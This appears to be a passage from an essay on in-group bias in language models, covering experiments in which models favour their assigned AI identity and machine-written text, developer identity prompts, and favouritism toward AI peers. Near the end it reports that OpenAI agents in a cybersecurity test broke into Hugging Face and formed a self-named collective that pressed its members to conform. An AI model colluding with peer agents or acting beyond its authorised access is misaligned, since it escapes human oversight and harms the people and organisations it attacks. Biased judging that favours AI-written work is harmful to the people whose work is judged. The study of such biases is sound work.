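The preference followed the assigned name, even when the name was "Kingo", a model the researchers had made up. It also affected judgements that sounded more serious. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 out of 7 to a job candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When it was told that it was Gemini, it slightly preferred the candidate who praised Gemini.

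Lehr and colleagues do not believe that the models were playing a role, because telling them to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model could treat neutrality as part of the role and still write what a program called ChatGPT might be expected to write. They also found that models with no assigned name linked "me" with good words, which is hard to explain as role-playing. But the models could have learned this link from human writing, since people tend to think well of themselves.

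Immelmann's finches still preferred their foster species after years with their own species, whereas a single sentence reversed GPT-4o's preference. The test therefore does not measure anything like the lasting effect of an upbringing.

### Text that sounds familiar

A model can also favour AIs when no label identifies them. In an article on "AI–AI bias", Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two consumer products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently leaned towards the option that a language model had described.

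The prompt did not tell the models which side to take, so an assigned identity cannot explain the result, but familiarity can. A model's training shapes both how it writes and what it judges to be good writing, so it may prefer machine-written text in the way a chick prefers the box it grew up with. The machine-written descriptions may also have been better, at least by the standards that training rewards. Lehr and colleagues make a similar point about experiments in which models prefer their own writing. A model may write in a certain style because it judges that style to be good, much as a person imitates an admired author.

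People whose work such systems judge could lose out in any of these cases, even if the model does not see itself as an AI or people as outsiders. A person who wrote like a machine would presumably benefit too.

### What developers tell models they are

Neither Viki nor Washoe could say what she was, though Washoe could say what other chimpanzees were. A language model will answer the question directly, but its answer is poor evidence of what it is. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, without first telling them their names, both replied that they were Claude 2.0.

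Developers usually tell their models what they are. The hidden instructions on OpenAI's website reportedly begin, "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, goes much further, describing at length the character the company hopes to give its models. It presents Claude as a new kind of entity, different from humans and from the AIs of science fiction. It also stresses that the record of human civilisation shaped Claude, and that Claude need not see humans and AIs as opposing camps.

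Anthropic thus hopes that Claude will belong with humans somewhat as a livestock-guarding dog belongs with sheep. It is not trying to persuade Claude that it is human. None of these experiments tested whether the constitution has that effect. Lehr and colleagues tested a Claude model, but before Anthropic published the constitution.

Soffer and colleagues looked at the guidance on other AIs in the constitution and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec. They found much about whose instructions a model should follow, but little about how much weight it should give another AI that disagrees with it. They could not tell whether the favouritism towards AI peers arose because of training or despite training. They expect that training agents to work together could strengthen the favouritism.

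Agents may also form groups that nobody assigned. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Soffer and colleagues, the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and pressed one another to conform. Their shared task and ability to exchange messages would be enough to make them a team. People on a team can also give it a name and still see outsiders as human.
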